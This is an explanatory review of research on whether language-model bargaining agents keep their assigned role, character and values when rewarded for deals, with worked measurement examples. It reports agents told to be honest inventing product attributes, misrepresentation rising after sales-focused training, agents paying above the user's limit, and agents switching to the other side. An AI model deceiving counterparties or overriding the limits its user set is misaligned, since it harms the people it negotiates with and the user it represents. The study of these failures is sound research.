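# Do Language-Model Agents Keep Their Assigned Personas When Rewarded for Making Deals?

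## What does it mean for a bargaining agent to keep its identity?

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, to repeatedly choose its next message or action until a task ends. When two such agents negotiate, usually one for a buyer and the other for a seller, they exchange messages and offers until one side accepts, one side leaves or the rounds run out. Before the first message, each agent receives a system prompt, hidden from the other side, with instructions about who it is, what it should aim for and what it must not do. The identity in that prompt is the agent's assigned persona. It can be as simple as "you are the buyer", or it can include a temperament and a set of principles. The prompt usually describes a payoff as well, and some developers also train the model on the deals it makes. The persona and the payoff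 sometimes favour different actions, and a small experimental literature examines what agents do in those cases.

Early work treated personas mostly as a nuisance. In *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations*, Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave two agents private payoff tables for matters such as a rental agreement. They described the agents only as representatives of the two parties, to limit the influence of any particular persona. Later experiments assign personas on purpose.

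In the environment that Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues built for *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), an agent can make an offer, accept or reject one, send a message, look up market prices or quit, and a negotiation lasts at most ten rounds. Offers are sent separately from messages because it can be unclear whether a price mentioned in free conversation is a binding offer. This separation lets a computer calculate each side's payoff. Persona fidelity, meaning how closely an agent's words and choices match its assigned persona, is harder to calculate, and researchers often rely on a second language model to judge it.

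An agent keeps its identity if its behaviour continues to fit the description it started with. Persistence is fidelity to that description over the turns of a conversation and when incentives change. Neither requires the model to have a self. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), the usual reference, treats the model as a simulator that produces characters, and warns against ascribing beliefs or goals to the dialogue agent merely because the character appears to have them.

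### Role, character and values

A full persona has three layers. The role is the side whose interests the agent represents. The character is the agent's temperament or manner, such as stubbornness, generosity or warmth. The values are principles the agent should follow whatever its character, such as not lying to the other party.

Real prompts do not always separate role, character and values. *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024) puts the role under "identity" but the character under the objective, which describes the agent as strategic, aggressive and patient. *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) has separate fields for role, goal, valuation and "social behaviour". One of its behaviours is a performer who exaggerates neediness to win concessions. This describes a manner but also permits the agent to mislead, so the line between character and values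 is not sharp. *Deep Persona* (Dror, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2026) instead divides a persona by depth, into observable expression, underlying beliefs and core drives. That division suits building convincing characters, but role, character and values are more useful for bargaining, because a reward can affect one of them without affecting the others.

In one example of an agent losing its role, from *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025), a customer agent was booking a hotel room for a person. Partway through, it began to talk like the hotel and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted. The paper calls this failure echoing. Its prompt template tells agents to maximise a utility score, so we can't tell from this example whether the score contributed to the failure.

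An agent can also keep bargaining for its own side but stop acting in character. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) tests a broker against freight carriers with set personas, including a "hardliner" that should walk away if it has no acceptable price by the eighth round. Some carriers were simple algorithms and others were language models. The language-model hardliners reached agreement more often than the algorithmic ones, which suggests that they sometimes ignored their deadline for walking away. The comparison did not vary what the carriers earned, so the models may have been pursuing profit or may just have been agreeable.

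The clearest case involving values comes from product listings rather than haggling. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, instructed seller agents to be honest and then had them compete for customers. The agents still invented product attributes at rates of 63 to 80 per cent, depending on the model. The study also provides some evidence about incentives, since the rate was negligible when a seller's product had no close rival and rose sharply when sellers offered nearly identical products.

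A single score for "staying in character" can combine different kinds of failure. In *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025), which tests agents over many social encounters, a judging model first checks whether an agent has confused its own identity, then whether its actions fit its personality and values, and gives one score from 0 to 10 for both. A buyer who starts acting as the seller and a gruff buyer who turns polite could both lose points, and the score alone would not show which had happened.

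### What a deal is worth

Suppose a buyer will pay at most $70 for a used bicycle and the seller will take no less than $50. These limits are their reservation prices, beyond which each would rather walk away. The $20 gap is the surplus, and the price determines how they divide it. At $62, the buyer gains $8 (70 − 62) and the seller gains $12 (62 − 50). In most experiments, both get nothing if they fail to agree, so any price between $50 and $70 leaves each at least as well off as no deal. If the buyer's limit were $45, no price would suit both, and the right outcome would be no deal.

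A persona restricts what the agent may do. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) gives buyers personas such as a "budget-conscious shopper" stocking up on rice, and sets the reservation price separately as a private number. That description is compatible with many prices, but other personas are stricter. Suppose the bicycle buyer's persona rules out paying more than $60, although the buyer's true limit is $70, and the seller's last offer is $66. Accepting would earn the buyer $4 and refusing would earn nothing, so staying in character costs $4.

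In general:

*cost of staying in character = best payoff available to the agent − best payoff available within its persona*

The cost of keeping a persona is never negative, because whatever the persona allows is also available to an agent without one. The cost is often zero. If the last offer is $58, for example, a buyer faithful to its persona and a buyer who cares only about money will both accept, so their decisions do not show which is which. A test therefore needs situations where the cost is positive, because only those put a persona under reward pressure.

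The cost also depends on what the reward counts. One possible rule pays the agent a point for every deal, whatever the price:

| Outcome | Buyer's payoff | Seller's payoff | One point per deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal at $51 | $19 | $1 | 1 |
| Deal at $62 | $8 | $12 | 1 |
| Deal at $66 | $4 | $16 | 1 |
| Deal at $69 | $1 | $19 | 1 |
| Deal at $75 | −$5 | $25 | 1 |
| No deal | $0 | $0 | 0 |

A buyer rewarded under that rule scores the same full point for paying $51, $69, or even $75, which is a loss. The rule therefore discourages the stubborn character that refuses $66, and it also ignores the buyer's interests. A reward equal to the buyer's own gain fits the role, but it discourages a generous character from giving money away and discourages honesty wherever a lie would improve the price. In *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025), a simulated salesperson talked to a fixed buyer for three rounds, and adjustments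 to the model that made the salesperson more honest also made it worse at selling.

The deal rate, the share of negotiations that end in agreement, is weak evidence of whether an agent has served its side. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates it from the money an agent earns. If an agent earns nothing without a deal, its expected payoff is the probability of a deal multiplied by the average payoff of the deals it makes. A buyer with a limit of $70 who always closes at $66 gains $4 on average, while one who closes only half the time, but at $58, gains $6. Zhang and colleagues tested 13 agents and found that the leading models reach nearly every possible deal but differ in how much of the surplus they take.

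In the bicycle example, stubbornness costs the buyer $4 at the last offer, when no more bargaining is possible. Earlier, the same stubbornness might have convinced the seller that $60 really was the buyer's ceiling, and a sale at that price would have gained the buyer $10. In a tournament between five models by Bergemann and colleagues, firmness also went with better results. The best performer opened far from its limit, conceded in measured steps, and had both the largest share of the surplus and the highest deal rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which gave way quickly as a buyer, took 24.3 per cent of the surplus and closed the fewest deals of any buyer. These results reflect the models' default characters, meaning how they behave when nobody assigns them a temperament, and the link is a correlation. Still, it makes it likely that a reward for surplus puts more pressure on an accommodating buyer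 than on a tough one.

### Stated reward and training reward

Developers can state a reward in an agent's prompt or use it to train the model. Shekkizhar and colleagues state it in the system prompt, which begins with the agent's identity, followed by an order to "MAXIMIZE your utility score", then the objectives and the private formula for the score. This doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, so if the order is removed, the next conversation still starts from the same model.

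A training reward changes a model's weights and need not appear in its input. In reinforcement learning, developers have the model attempt a task many times, score the attempts, and adjust the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Bergemann and colleagues ran each negotiation eight times and rewarded attempts that scored above their group's average. The score depended on whether the agent's commands were well formed, whether its offers were consistent, and what share of the surplus it won.

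In that experiment, the stated reward and the training reward conflicted. The prompt forbade deals at a loss, but the surplus part of the training score rewarded only profitable deals and gave zero both for accepting a losing deal and for walking away. Bergemann and colleagues attribute the trained model's bias towards closing deals to this scoring. An agent can therefore depart from its instructions after training even though they remain unchanged in the prompt.

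Models can also be trained on commercial success without reinforcement learning in the strict sense. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) fine-tuned models to imitate the sales pitches that simulated customers preferred. Misrepresentation increased despite instructions to stay truthful, but for Llama 3.1 8B, one of their two models, the largest rise was from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent of pitches. That is far below the rates of fabrication in Yang and colleagues' marketplace, where the pressure came from the prompt and the competition. The two tasks and measures differ too much to show which kind of reward is more harmful.

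### Adaptation is not always loss

People who bargain hard often concede just before a deadline, so a stubborn seller who drops the price then may be as stubborn as ever. The freight experiment builds this pattern into its personas. Its "deadline" carrier may concede at most 0.5 per cent of the negotiable range per round early on and 12 per cent late, and its hardliner's limit rises from 1 to 8 per cent. A big concession from either persona is therefore in character late in the negotiation but would not be in round two.

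Character shows more in a pattern over several turns than in any one offer. In the refund disputes of *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026), both groups of buyers made concessions, but highly agreeable ones had conceded over 40 per cent by the final turns, while disagreeable ones stayed below 10 per cent for most of the dialogue. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026) reports a sharper case, in which disagreeable GPT-4o agents left their opening offer in 90 per cent of runs, almost as often as agents with no assigned personality, yet accepted a deal in only 1 per cent. Their assigned personality was visible in how rarely they accepted a deal, but not in how often they changed their offers.

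The reservation price is one of the things a bargaining agent should not compromise on. In early versions of their experiment, Deng and colleagues noticed agents compromising on this minimum acceptable price as if it were a target. A seller agent that does this fails in its role, because the seller's own interests rule out such a deal. Repeatedly telling the agents that the minimum was absolute stopped the behaviour except in very rare cases.

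In most of the evidence on this subject, it is also hard to tell why an agent gives up its persona. An agent that drops a tough persona and accepts a deal may be following the reward, but it could equally be returning to its default character, which in many models is accommodating. *EpiAgent* (2026) starts from the premise that language-model agents tend to converge on average strategies whatever persona they have. Since the reward and the default character would both lead to the same deal at $66, an experimenter has to separate them by holding the persona fixed and changing the reward, or by picking a reward that favours the opposite of the default.

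### Simulated people and agents that act for users

Researchers use bargaining agents as stand-ins for people. *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (2025) simulated 250 buyer–seller disputes with each of four models, giving the agents personality traits and priorities that matched the distribution in human data. If such agents all drift towards one temperament when money is at stake, their behaviour won't reflect the variety in their prompts. Agents that follow their personas too closely can also mislead researchers. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) gave four agents roles in environmental policy games, including an industrialist. In scenarios where polluting paid best, agents with personas almost never settled on the polluting outcome, even when they were shown the full payoff table. An industrialist agent that ignores profit may fit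 its assigned description but be a poor model of real industrialists.

Someone who sends an agent to buy a bicycle cares most that it keeps to its role and the spending limit, and probably that it is somewhat honest. The stubborn manner is only a means to a good deal, so the user might be glad to see the agent drop it and buy at $66, which is $4 below a limit of $70. But if "nothing above $60" was the user's budget and not a bargaining pose, buying at $66 is disobedience, even though a payoff formula with a limit of $70 would count it as a success.

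## How can one tell whether an assigned identity has persisted?

A buyer whose persona forbids paying more than $60 has clearly broken it by paying $66. Most personas don't include a number like this. If a prompt describes a generous seller, someone has to decide how much generosity is enough, and whether a seller who is friendly for nine messages but refuses to lower the price in the tenth still counts as generous. Researchers have tried having a judge assess the transcript, questioning the agent, and examining its offers, but these methods can give different results for the same agent.

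### Handing the transcript to a judge

Researchers usually measure this with a second language model, called an LLM judge. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had a judge score each reply from 1 to 5 for knowledge (whether it fits the persona's background), style, and in-character consistency, which an agent loses by, for example, calling itself a language model. To check the judge, one of the researchers scored 250 outputs by hand. The two sets of scores agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is respectable, but it covers only one judge and one person. Shekkizhar and colleagues also rely on an LLM judge, in their case to detect echoing.

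A judge that has read the persona may be biased towards finding it in the transcript. In *Can LLM Agents Maintain a Persona in Discourse?*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) set each of two debating agents to high or low on each of the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They avoided this bias by having five models infer the settings, without being told them, from text presented as human writing. The judges' agreement varied by trait, with kappa reaching 0.70 for openness in one set of debates but never rising above 0.29 for extraversion. When judges agree this little about whether a speaker is extraverted, a fall in their extraversion scores is weak evidence that the speaker has changed.

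Judges can also agree with one another and all be wrong. Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Stable Personas*. They gave agents personas with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD symptoms, and three judges who had not seen the persona prompts rated the symptoms on a 36-point clinical scale. Five psychologists also rated 20 of the texts. Their average ratings closely matched the judges', with an intraclass correlation of 0.95 (1 would be perfect), but with so few texts the confidence interval ran from 0.57 to 0.99. The psychologists also read short narratives, not conversations. When the three judges rated conversations, their agreement with one another fell from 0.83 after six turns to 0.69 after eighteen, so the ratings were least reliable late in the conversation, when drift should be greatest.

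Length can bias a judge too. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *MOA* that longer replies with more facts may score higher for persona knowledge even when the facts are redundant. A talkative seller could therefore seem more in character than a terse one who offers the same prices.

### Checking each line for consistency

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, break the judging into yes-or-no questions. They worked with models playing a student, a patient or a chat partner, and wanted scores that could later serve as training rewards. The judge J compares two pieces of text and returns 1 if they are consistent and 0 if they are not. For a persona prompt P and an agent's lines r₁ to r_T, the scores are:

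*prompt-to-line = (1/T) × Σₜ J(P, rₜ)*

*line-to-line = (1/(T − 1)) × Σₜ minᵢ﹤ₜ J(rᵢ, rₜ), starting from the second line*

*Q&A = (1/(T × K)) × Σₜ Σₖ J(aₖ, âₜₖ)*

Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of lines that fit the prompt. Line-to-line consistency is the share of lines that contradict no earlier line. To measure Q&A consistency, a model writes questions about the persona, such as whether a patient is comfortable in crowds. It answers each question once from the prompt and once from the dialogue up to a given turn, and the score is the share of questions on which the two answers match.

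If a seller with a generous persona haggles like a miser from the first line to the last, it gets a perfect line-to-line score of 1 and a prompt-to-line score of 0. Llama-8B showed a milder version of this gap in open-ended conversation, scoring 0.99 line-to-line and only 0.62 prompt-to-line. Line-to-line consistency therefore shows whether an agent is coherent, not whether it has kept its assigned persona.

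The prompt-to-line score is the right measure of persistence, but it weights every line equally. If an agent with a friendly persona writes nine friendly lines and one flat refusal to lower the price, it scores 0.9, although only the refusal affects the money. Abdulhai and colleagues also acknowledge that their scores may penalise justified changes of tone or view. In a negotiation, that could include a stubborn seller's concession just before the deadline.

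For the human validation, annotators rated dialogue snippets from 1 to 6, and the researchers counted 4 and above as consistent. On prompt-to-line consistency, the judge agreed with people on 75 to 90 per cent of snippets, depending on the task, while pairs of people agreed with each other on 71 to 75 per cent. The paper's text and tables give different overall averages, but in both the judge agrees with people more than people agree with each other. Human agreement is a fairly easy standard to beat here, because people disagreed about a quarter of the snippets, leaving no firm answer for the judge to match. On Q&A consistency in open-ended conversation, the judge agreed with people 49.6 per cent of the time, about the same as random guessing.

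When an agent forgot its role, Abdulhai and colleagues generated the reply again. Their scores therefore leave out many of the cases in which an agent changes sides, an especially serious failure in bargaining.

### Questioning the agent

Psychologists measure personality with questionnaires, and researchers can give the same ones to a language model. They pause the dialogue at different points, have the agent answer as itself, and compare its trait scores. This test is easy to run and repeat, but the persona's description is usually still in the prompt, so the agent can answer correctly by repeating it.

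An agent can still describe itself according to its persona after it has stopped acting that way, as when a buyer calls itself stubborn immediately after giving way. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues found that between turns 6 and 18 of a conversation, the self-reported symptoms of agents with high-symptom personas rose by 0.20 points on a 36-point scale, while judges' ratings of what those agents said fell by 3.50 points. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports a similar gap between self-description and choices. Assigning an agreeable persona strongly raised a model's self-reported agreeableness, but one mostly could not tell from its sycophancy, or how readily it deferred to others, whether it had been assigned the persona. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) distinguishes a persona that the conversation still represents from one that the agent still enacts.

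Samuel, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *PersonaGym*, ask about situations instead of traits. One model picks settings that suit the persona from a list of 150 and writes questions for each. The agent answers, and two judges score the answers from 1 to 5, using a rubric with a sample answer for every score. The questions cover five dimensions:

- **Expected action:** choosing what the persona would do in a situation.
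- **Action justification:** explaining an action in a way that fits the persona.
- **Linguistic habits:** using the persona's tone, jargon and manner of speech.
- **Persona consistency:** keeping to the persona's attributes when asked about them directly.
- **Toxicity control:** responding appropriately to provocation.

The PersonaScore is the average over the dimensions. Toxicity control can conflict with the other dimensions, since an agent could lose points for faithfully playing an abusive haggler. Across 200 personas and 10,000 questions, GPT-4.1 had the same PersonaScore as the much smaller Llama-3-8B, so a more capable model isn't necessarily better at playing a persona.

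PersonaGym measures fidelity but not persistence. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026) points out that the agent answers each question separately, so the persona has no time to drift. *Beyond Recall* (2026) describes the benchmark as multi-turn, which doesn't match that procedure, but it raises the more serious objection that a system could keep up a persona's voice without predicting what such a person would decide. The expected-action questions partly meet this objection because they ask for a decision, but the decision is hypothetical, so an agent playing a generous seller gives up nothing by taking $15 off the price of an imaginary bicycle.

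*Agent Identity Evals* covers longer periods. In it, Perrier and Bennett (2025) define five scores. Identifiability is the share of fresh starts in which the agent describes itself as its prompt does. Continuity is the share of earlier facts it can use later on, such as an ID number it received three turns before. Consistency is how often it gives equivalent answers to paraphrased questions. The scores for persistence and recovery bear most directly on drift. For persistence, the agent states who it is and what it is trying to do in each of D sessions, producing statements F₁ to F_D, and d is the distance between two statements:

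*persistence = average over t of max(0, 1 − d(Fₜ, Fₜ₊₁) / (largest distance between any two statements + ε))*

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The formula compares each change with the agent's own largest change, which can give misleading scores. An agent that moves from generous to ruthless in ten equal steps scores 0.9, because each step is a tenth of the total distance, even though nothing of the original persona remains. With only two sessions, even a trivial rewording gives a score close to 0. Perrier and Bennett avoid this problem in their plots of drift by comparing every description with the first one, which is the better choice for a bargaining agent.

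Their recovery score has no counterpart in the other methods. It measures how far an agent returns toward its original state after being corrected, so one that returns three quarters of the way scores 0.75. This could distinguish a negotiator that has lost its persona from one that only needed reminding. Like most of the framework, though, the score depends on what the agent writes about itself.

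### Reading the offers

Bargaining agents attach a price to every offer, which leaves a record that few other role-players provide. An experimenter can ignore what the agent writes about itself and look at three kinds of behaviour.

The opening offer is the agent's first price. If the agent moves first, nothing the other side does can have influenced it, which makes it a clean measure of character, but it can't show drift because it happens only once. Concessions cover the rest of the negotiation. For a seller, one way to express them is:

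*concession share = (opening offer − final offer) / (opening offer − reservation price)*

A seller with a limit of $50 who opens at $80 and ends at $62 has conceded $18 of a possible $30, or 60 per cent. A tougher buyer will extract more from the same seller, so every condition of an experiment should use the same opponent, ideally a simple program with fixed rules. Walk-aways, the negotiations that the agent ends without a deal, test a persona only when staying in character reduces the agent's reward.

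Relying on any one of these signs is unsafe. In the team experiment described earlier, only refusals to accept a deal distinguished the disagreeable agents from the others. Offers also don't show whether an agent is honest, because a seller can lie about a cracked frame at any price.

A judge can score an agent's actions one at a time. In *ID-RAG* (2025), GPT-4.1 reads a record of the agent's identity and a single action, writes a sentence on how well they fit, and gives a score from 1 to 10, where 5 means neutral or unrelated. This method assesses the agent's choices separately from how it describes itself. But most offers would probably score near 5, because a judge can't tell whether asking $64 for a bicycle is generous or mean without knowing what the same model would have asked without the persona.

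That comparison is worth making before the main experiment begins. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) tested eight persona descriptions, ranging from risk-averse to risk-seeking, on 50 agents each, and used the agents' choices in a foraging game to estimate how much risk they would take. The estimates rose almost exactly in step with the descriptions, and the study kept three personas with widely spaced values of 0.33, 0.70 and 1.40, compared with 0.74 for human players. None of the descriptions mentioned the game, so the agents had to infer from a disposition what to choose. A bargaining study could do the same with "generous" and "stubborn" and drop any description that doesn't change the agents' opening offers.

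### How much fades when nothing is at stake

Agents lose some of their assigned identity even when nobody mentions money, so anyone who claims that a reward weakens personas has to subtract that loss first.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues provide the best evidence on the size and direction of persona drift. They gave seven models eight fictional personas, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, and kept the conversations going for more than 100 rounds. They also ran every model without a persona. In some conversations the user interviewed the character about itself, and in others the user asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe or a plan for four days in Lyon. All three fidelity scores fell in both kinds of conversation, but they fell further when the user asked for help. In personality interviews, the models' traits moved away from the character's and towards those of the same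 model with no persona.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues also searched for word patterns that distinguished persona replies from default ones, and by the last round they found 41 per cent fewer. Even the longest dialogue fitted within the models' context windows, so the drop was not due to earlier text being cut off. The drop was smaller in larger models, but it occurred in all of them.

A series of tasks such as recipe requests drew the models out of character more than questions about the character did, even though the tasks carried no payoff. Haggling is also a task, so agents who haggle for a score will probably seem less faithful than agents who just chat, and some of the difference will come from having a job to do. To isolate the effect of reward, the control should be the same negotiation without the payoff.

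Few negotiations last 100 rounds, and those of Bergemann and colleagues stop at ten. The 18-turn conversations of Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues are closer to that length. Between turns 6 and 18, the judges' ratings fell by 3.50 points for high-symptom personas and 2.40 for moderate ones, even though the agents' partner only listened and asked simple questions. For comparison, high-symptom personas scored about 20 in the study's single-turn narratives. Ratings for agents with no persona rose by only 0.40. For the high-symptom persona, the fall was 5.5 points with GPT 5.1 and 1.6 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. At each checkpoint the judges rated everything the agent had said so far, including the early turns, so the last few turns on their own had probably changed more than these ratings did.

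Bhandari and colleagues used debates to test whether an assigned personality is recognisable, not whether it persists. They didn't track it from turn to turn, and they had no condition without a persona. Three of their judges correctly identified high agreeableness, openness and conscientiousness more than 90 per cent of the time, but did notably worse when these traits were set low. A model with no persona may well sound agreeable, open and conscientious anyway, so its default character could account for part of that success.

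A separate analysis, based on counting types of words, found that GPT-4o's language matched its assigned agreeableness in 68 per cent of cases with one debating partner and 65 per cent with another. With a DeepSeek model as its partner, the figure was 52 per cent, close to what guessing between high and low would give. An agent's partner can therefore affect how much of the agent's assigned personality shows in its language, even with no reward to compete for.

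An older study does have a condition without personas. Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, had pairs of agents discuss 36 personal questions and fill in psychological questionnaires after the 12th, 24th and 36th. The questionnaires had 40 subscales, and the study counted one as retained if its score did not change significantly. It added personas for the two models that had drifted most:

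| Subscales retained, out of 40 | No persona | Emotionally sensitive persona | Outgoing, goal-oriented persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7 | 10 | 16 |

Scores on most subscales changed even in agents without an assigned persona, so a study of persistence needs to measure such agents at every point and not only at the start. The personas seem to have made Llama's scores more stable and had little effect on GPT-4o's. Llama's apparent improvement may partly reflect smaller samples, which make real changes harder to detect. The study ran 10 conversations for each type of persona and 20 without one.

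Choi and colleagues also found that larger models drifted more, the reverse of what Luz de Araujo and colleagues found a year later. With no persona assigned, Llama 3.1 8B stayed stable on 23 of the 40 subscales, compared with 7 for the 405B version. But the small models often declined to discuss their lives, saying they were AIs, while the large ones invented pasts that then influenced their answers. The small models may therefore have drifted less because they had little identity to lose.

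There is no standard rate of persona loss to subtract when measuring the effect of reward. Before any training, the prompt-to-line scores in Abdulhai and colleagues' study ranged from 0.51 for a small Gemma model playing a student to 0.96 for Mistral-7B in open-ended conversation. None of these studies had agents bargain, so anyone studying reward has to measure the baseline with the same models and the same negotiation.

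### Crossing persona with reward

The design that isolates reward has four groups of agents. Half have the persona and half don't, and within each half, some have the reward and some don't. Everything else stays the same, including the product, the opponent, the reservation price and the number of rounds. The following prices are invented and show the average opening offers of bicycle sellers:

| | No reward | Reward |
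|---|---|---|
| Default seller | $75 | $76 |
| Generous seller | $60 | $70 |
| Effect of the persona | −$15 | −$6 |

The effect of a persona is the difference between how agents behave with it and how they behave without it. The surviving share is the part of that effect that remains under reward:

*surviving share = effect of the persona with reward / effect of the persona without reward*

In the example, the ratio is 6/15, or 40 per cent. The generous sellers still charge less than the others, but reward has removed more than half of their persona's effect.

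Comparing only two of the four groups would give the wrong impression. With only the generous sellers, an experimenter would see their price rise by $10 under reward but could not tell whether reward makes every seller ask for more. The default sellers' price also rises, but only by $1, so the other $9 comes from the weakening of the persona. With only the rewarded sellers, the experimenter would see the generous ones asking $6 less than the default ones, and the persona would seem to be working.

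A surviving share of 100 per cent means that reward left the persona's effect intact, and 0 means that reward erased the effect. A negative share means that the effect reversed. A share above 100 per cent means that the effect grew, which could happen, for instance, if a stubborn seller becomes even more stubborn when told to maximise profit.

The measure is relative, so it doesn't suit every kind of persona. Suppose reward had raised the default price to $85 and the generous price to $70. The gap would still be $15 and the surviving share 100 per cent, although the generous sellers would be asking $10 more than before. That result is reasonable for "be generous", which only has meaning in comparison with other sellers. For a fixed rule such as "never ask for more than $60", the experimenter should instead count how often agents break it.

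An experimenter who removes the reward from the prompt for comparison should remove only the payoff formula and the instruction to maximise it. Agents still need to know what they are selling and the least they can accept, or they have no basis for bargaining. Neutral text of about the same length should replace what was removed, because Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that a growing context may itself dilute a persona. For a reward used in training, the experimenter compares the model before and after training, each with and without the persona. However, any further training might weaken personas, so a fairer comparison is a model trained on the same negotiations with a reward unrelated to the persona.

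The design can also account for drift if the experimenter calculates both effects at the same round, because the denominator then includes the fading that would have happened anyway. A surviving share of 40 per cent in the first round would mean that the agents set the persona aside as soon as they read about the payoff. A share that starts near 100 per cent and falls would mean that reward speeds up drift. Manoranjan and Gaikwad's policy games, which vary both the personas and the payoff information, come close to this design.

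### What can spoil the comparison

Some personas seem durable because they match how the model would behave anyway. In Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues' study, the low-symptom persona was the most stable. In the single-turn narratives, judges gave it an average of 0.35 out of 36 and gave agents with no persona 2.19, so drifting back to the default would barely have changed its score. A study that used only this persona would have found near-perfect persistence. In bargaining, the equivalent is probably a polite, accommodating negotiator, so a good experiment includes personas on both sides of the default, such as a stubborn one and a generous one.

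Judges who respond to tone can miss a change in choices. A generous seller rewarded for making deals might keep its kind wording but raise its price from $60 to $70, and a judge reading the messages could still give it full marks. A judge could also mark down a seller that sends a curt message with a very good offer. One remedy is to score tone and choices separately, by giving one judge the messages without the prices and calculating the surviving share from the prices alone.

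*Back in Style* (2026), a pilot study that measures personas purely by writing style, found that telling them apart depended heavily on conversation length. If reward leads agents to close deals sooner, the transcripts get shorter, and a persona may seem to have faded only because there is less text in which to recognise it.

Analysing only completed deals is riskier still, because agents who stay in character may be the ones who walk away. In a hypothetical set of 100 negotiations, each buyer's persona forbids paying more than $60. Sixty buyers stay in character by walking away, ten buy the bicycle for $60 or less, and thirty give in and pay more. The persona is broken in 75 per cent of the 40 completed deals but in only 30 per cent of all the negotiations. With a generous persona, analysing only completed deals can instead understate how often sellers break character, because those who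 are too greedy to close a deal are left out. Reward usually changes the deal rate too, so the completed deals with and without it come from different mixes of negotiations. Opening offers avoid the problem as long as the experimenter keeps the failed negotiations, because every negotiation has an opening offer.

The surviving share also becomes unstable when the persona had little effect to begin with. If the two effects come from separate samples, have standard errors s₀ (without reward) and s₁ (with reward), and the effect without reward is E₀, the standard error of the surviving share S is roughly:

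*√(s₁² + S² × s₀²) / |E₀|*

Suppose both standard errors are $2. In the bicycle example, where E₀ is $15, the surviving share is 40 per cent, with a standard error of about 14 percentage points. If the persona had lowered the price by only $3 without reward and by $1.20 with it, the share would still be 40 per cent, but its standard error would be about 72 points. That result would be compatible with the persona having vanished and with it having survived completely. When E₀ is this close to zero, the approximation also stops working, because a small error can change the sign of E₀, the denominator.

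Testing the personas in advance, as *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* did, guards against this. The main experiment should still measure E₀ itself, because when personas are chosen for a large effect in a pilot, part of that effect will be due to luck. A study should also report all four averages alongside the surviving share, since a percentage doesn't show how large the effects were.

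## Do buyer and seller agents stay on their own side?

Of a persona's three layers, the role is where a lapse is easiest to recognise. People may disagree about whether an offer was generous, but an agent playing a hotel customer has clearly changed sides if it welcomes the hotel's agent to the hotel. Shekkizhar and colleagues, at the software company Salesforce, ran the main study of this failure, which is called echoing. An agent can also fail its side while still sounding loyal, by signing a contract that loses money or dropping a plan it has just agreed to.

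### The echoing experiment

Shekkizhar and colleagues paired a customer agent with a seller agent and gave each a private prompt and private tools. An agent could check the stock or save an offer before replying, but the other side saw only its final message. Three of the settings involved a sale: booking a hotel room, buying a car and procuring parts for a supply chain. The researchers paired each of 22 customer models with each of three seller models and ran each of the 66 configurations at least ten times, for more than 2,500 conversations. Some of the 22 are the same model at different levels of reasoning effort.

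In the sample hotel prompt, the customer must maximise a utility score. The score rises by one point for every dollar below a budget of $150 a night and falls by one for every dollar above it. Wi-Fi, which the customer requires, adds 5 points, and breakfast and late checkout add 3 each. The hotel's agent earns 10 points for completing a booking, 0.1 points per dollar of profit, and a few more for selling bigger beds and extra amenities.

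The researchers wrote three prompts for the customer agent, each defining its identity more strongly than the last. The minimal prompt only names the role. The behavioural prompt adds that the agent should act as someone who needs a room and wants the best value. The identity-boundary prompt also states that the agent represents only the customer's interests and has no responsibility for the hotel's revenue or occupancy.

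GPT-4o then judged whether an agent in each completed conversation had taken on its partner's role, which agent it was, and in which message this first happened. People reviewed 150 conversations, some flagged and some not, without seeing GPT-4o's verdicts, and agreed with them 91.1 per cent of the time. On a separate sample, GPT-4o flagged 28.0 per cent of conversations and GPT-4.1 flagged 46.2 per cent, so the measured rate of echoing still depends on the judge. Comparisons between customer models are therefore more reliable than any single rate.

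### A customer that starts selling

In one supply-chain conversation, OpenAI's o3, at high reasoning effort, played a customer looking for lithium-ion cells. The seller's agent replied that it had no details of such cells in its catalogue and offered general guidance instead. The customer's next message began "Great news—we can meet your requirements" and set out a formal proposal for 100,000 cells at $3.20 each, $320,000 in total, with delivery in 25 days. It ended by offering to answer any questions. The customer seems to have written the offer that the seller had failed to make.

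Shekkizhar and colleagues also read the reasoning traces, the notes some models write before they answer. These rarely included a check of the agent's role, and the models often seemed to infer their role from the conversation instead of the prompt. Traces are weak evidence of why a model acted as it did, and the researchers warn that some looked like justifications for decisions the model had already made.

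An agent that speaks for the other side can still bargain well. In one car sale, the seller asked $35,500 for a Toyota and another $500 for a backup camera. The customer, a Gemini 2.5 Pro agent, answered like a salesperson, offering to "include the backup camera for you" and keep the total at $35,000. The seller accepted, which saved the customer $1,000.

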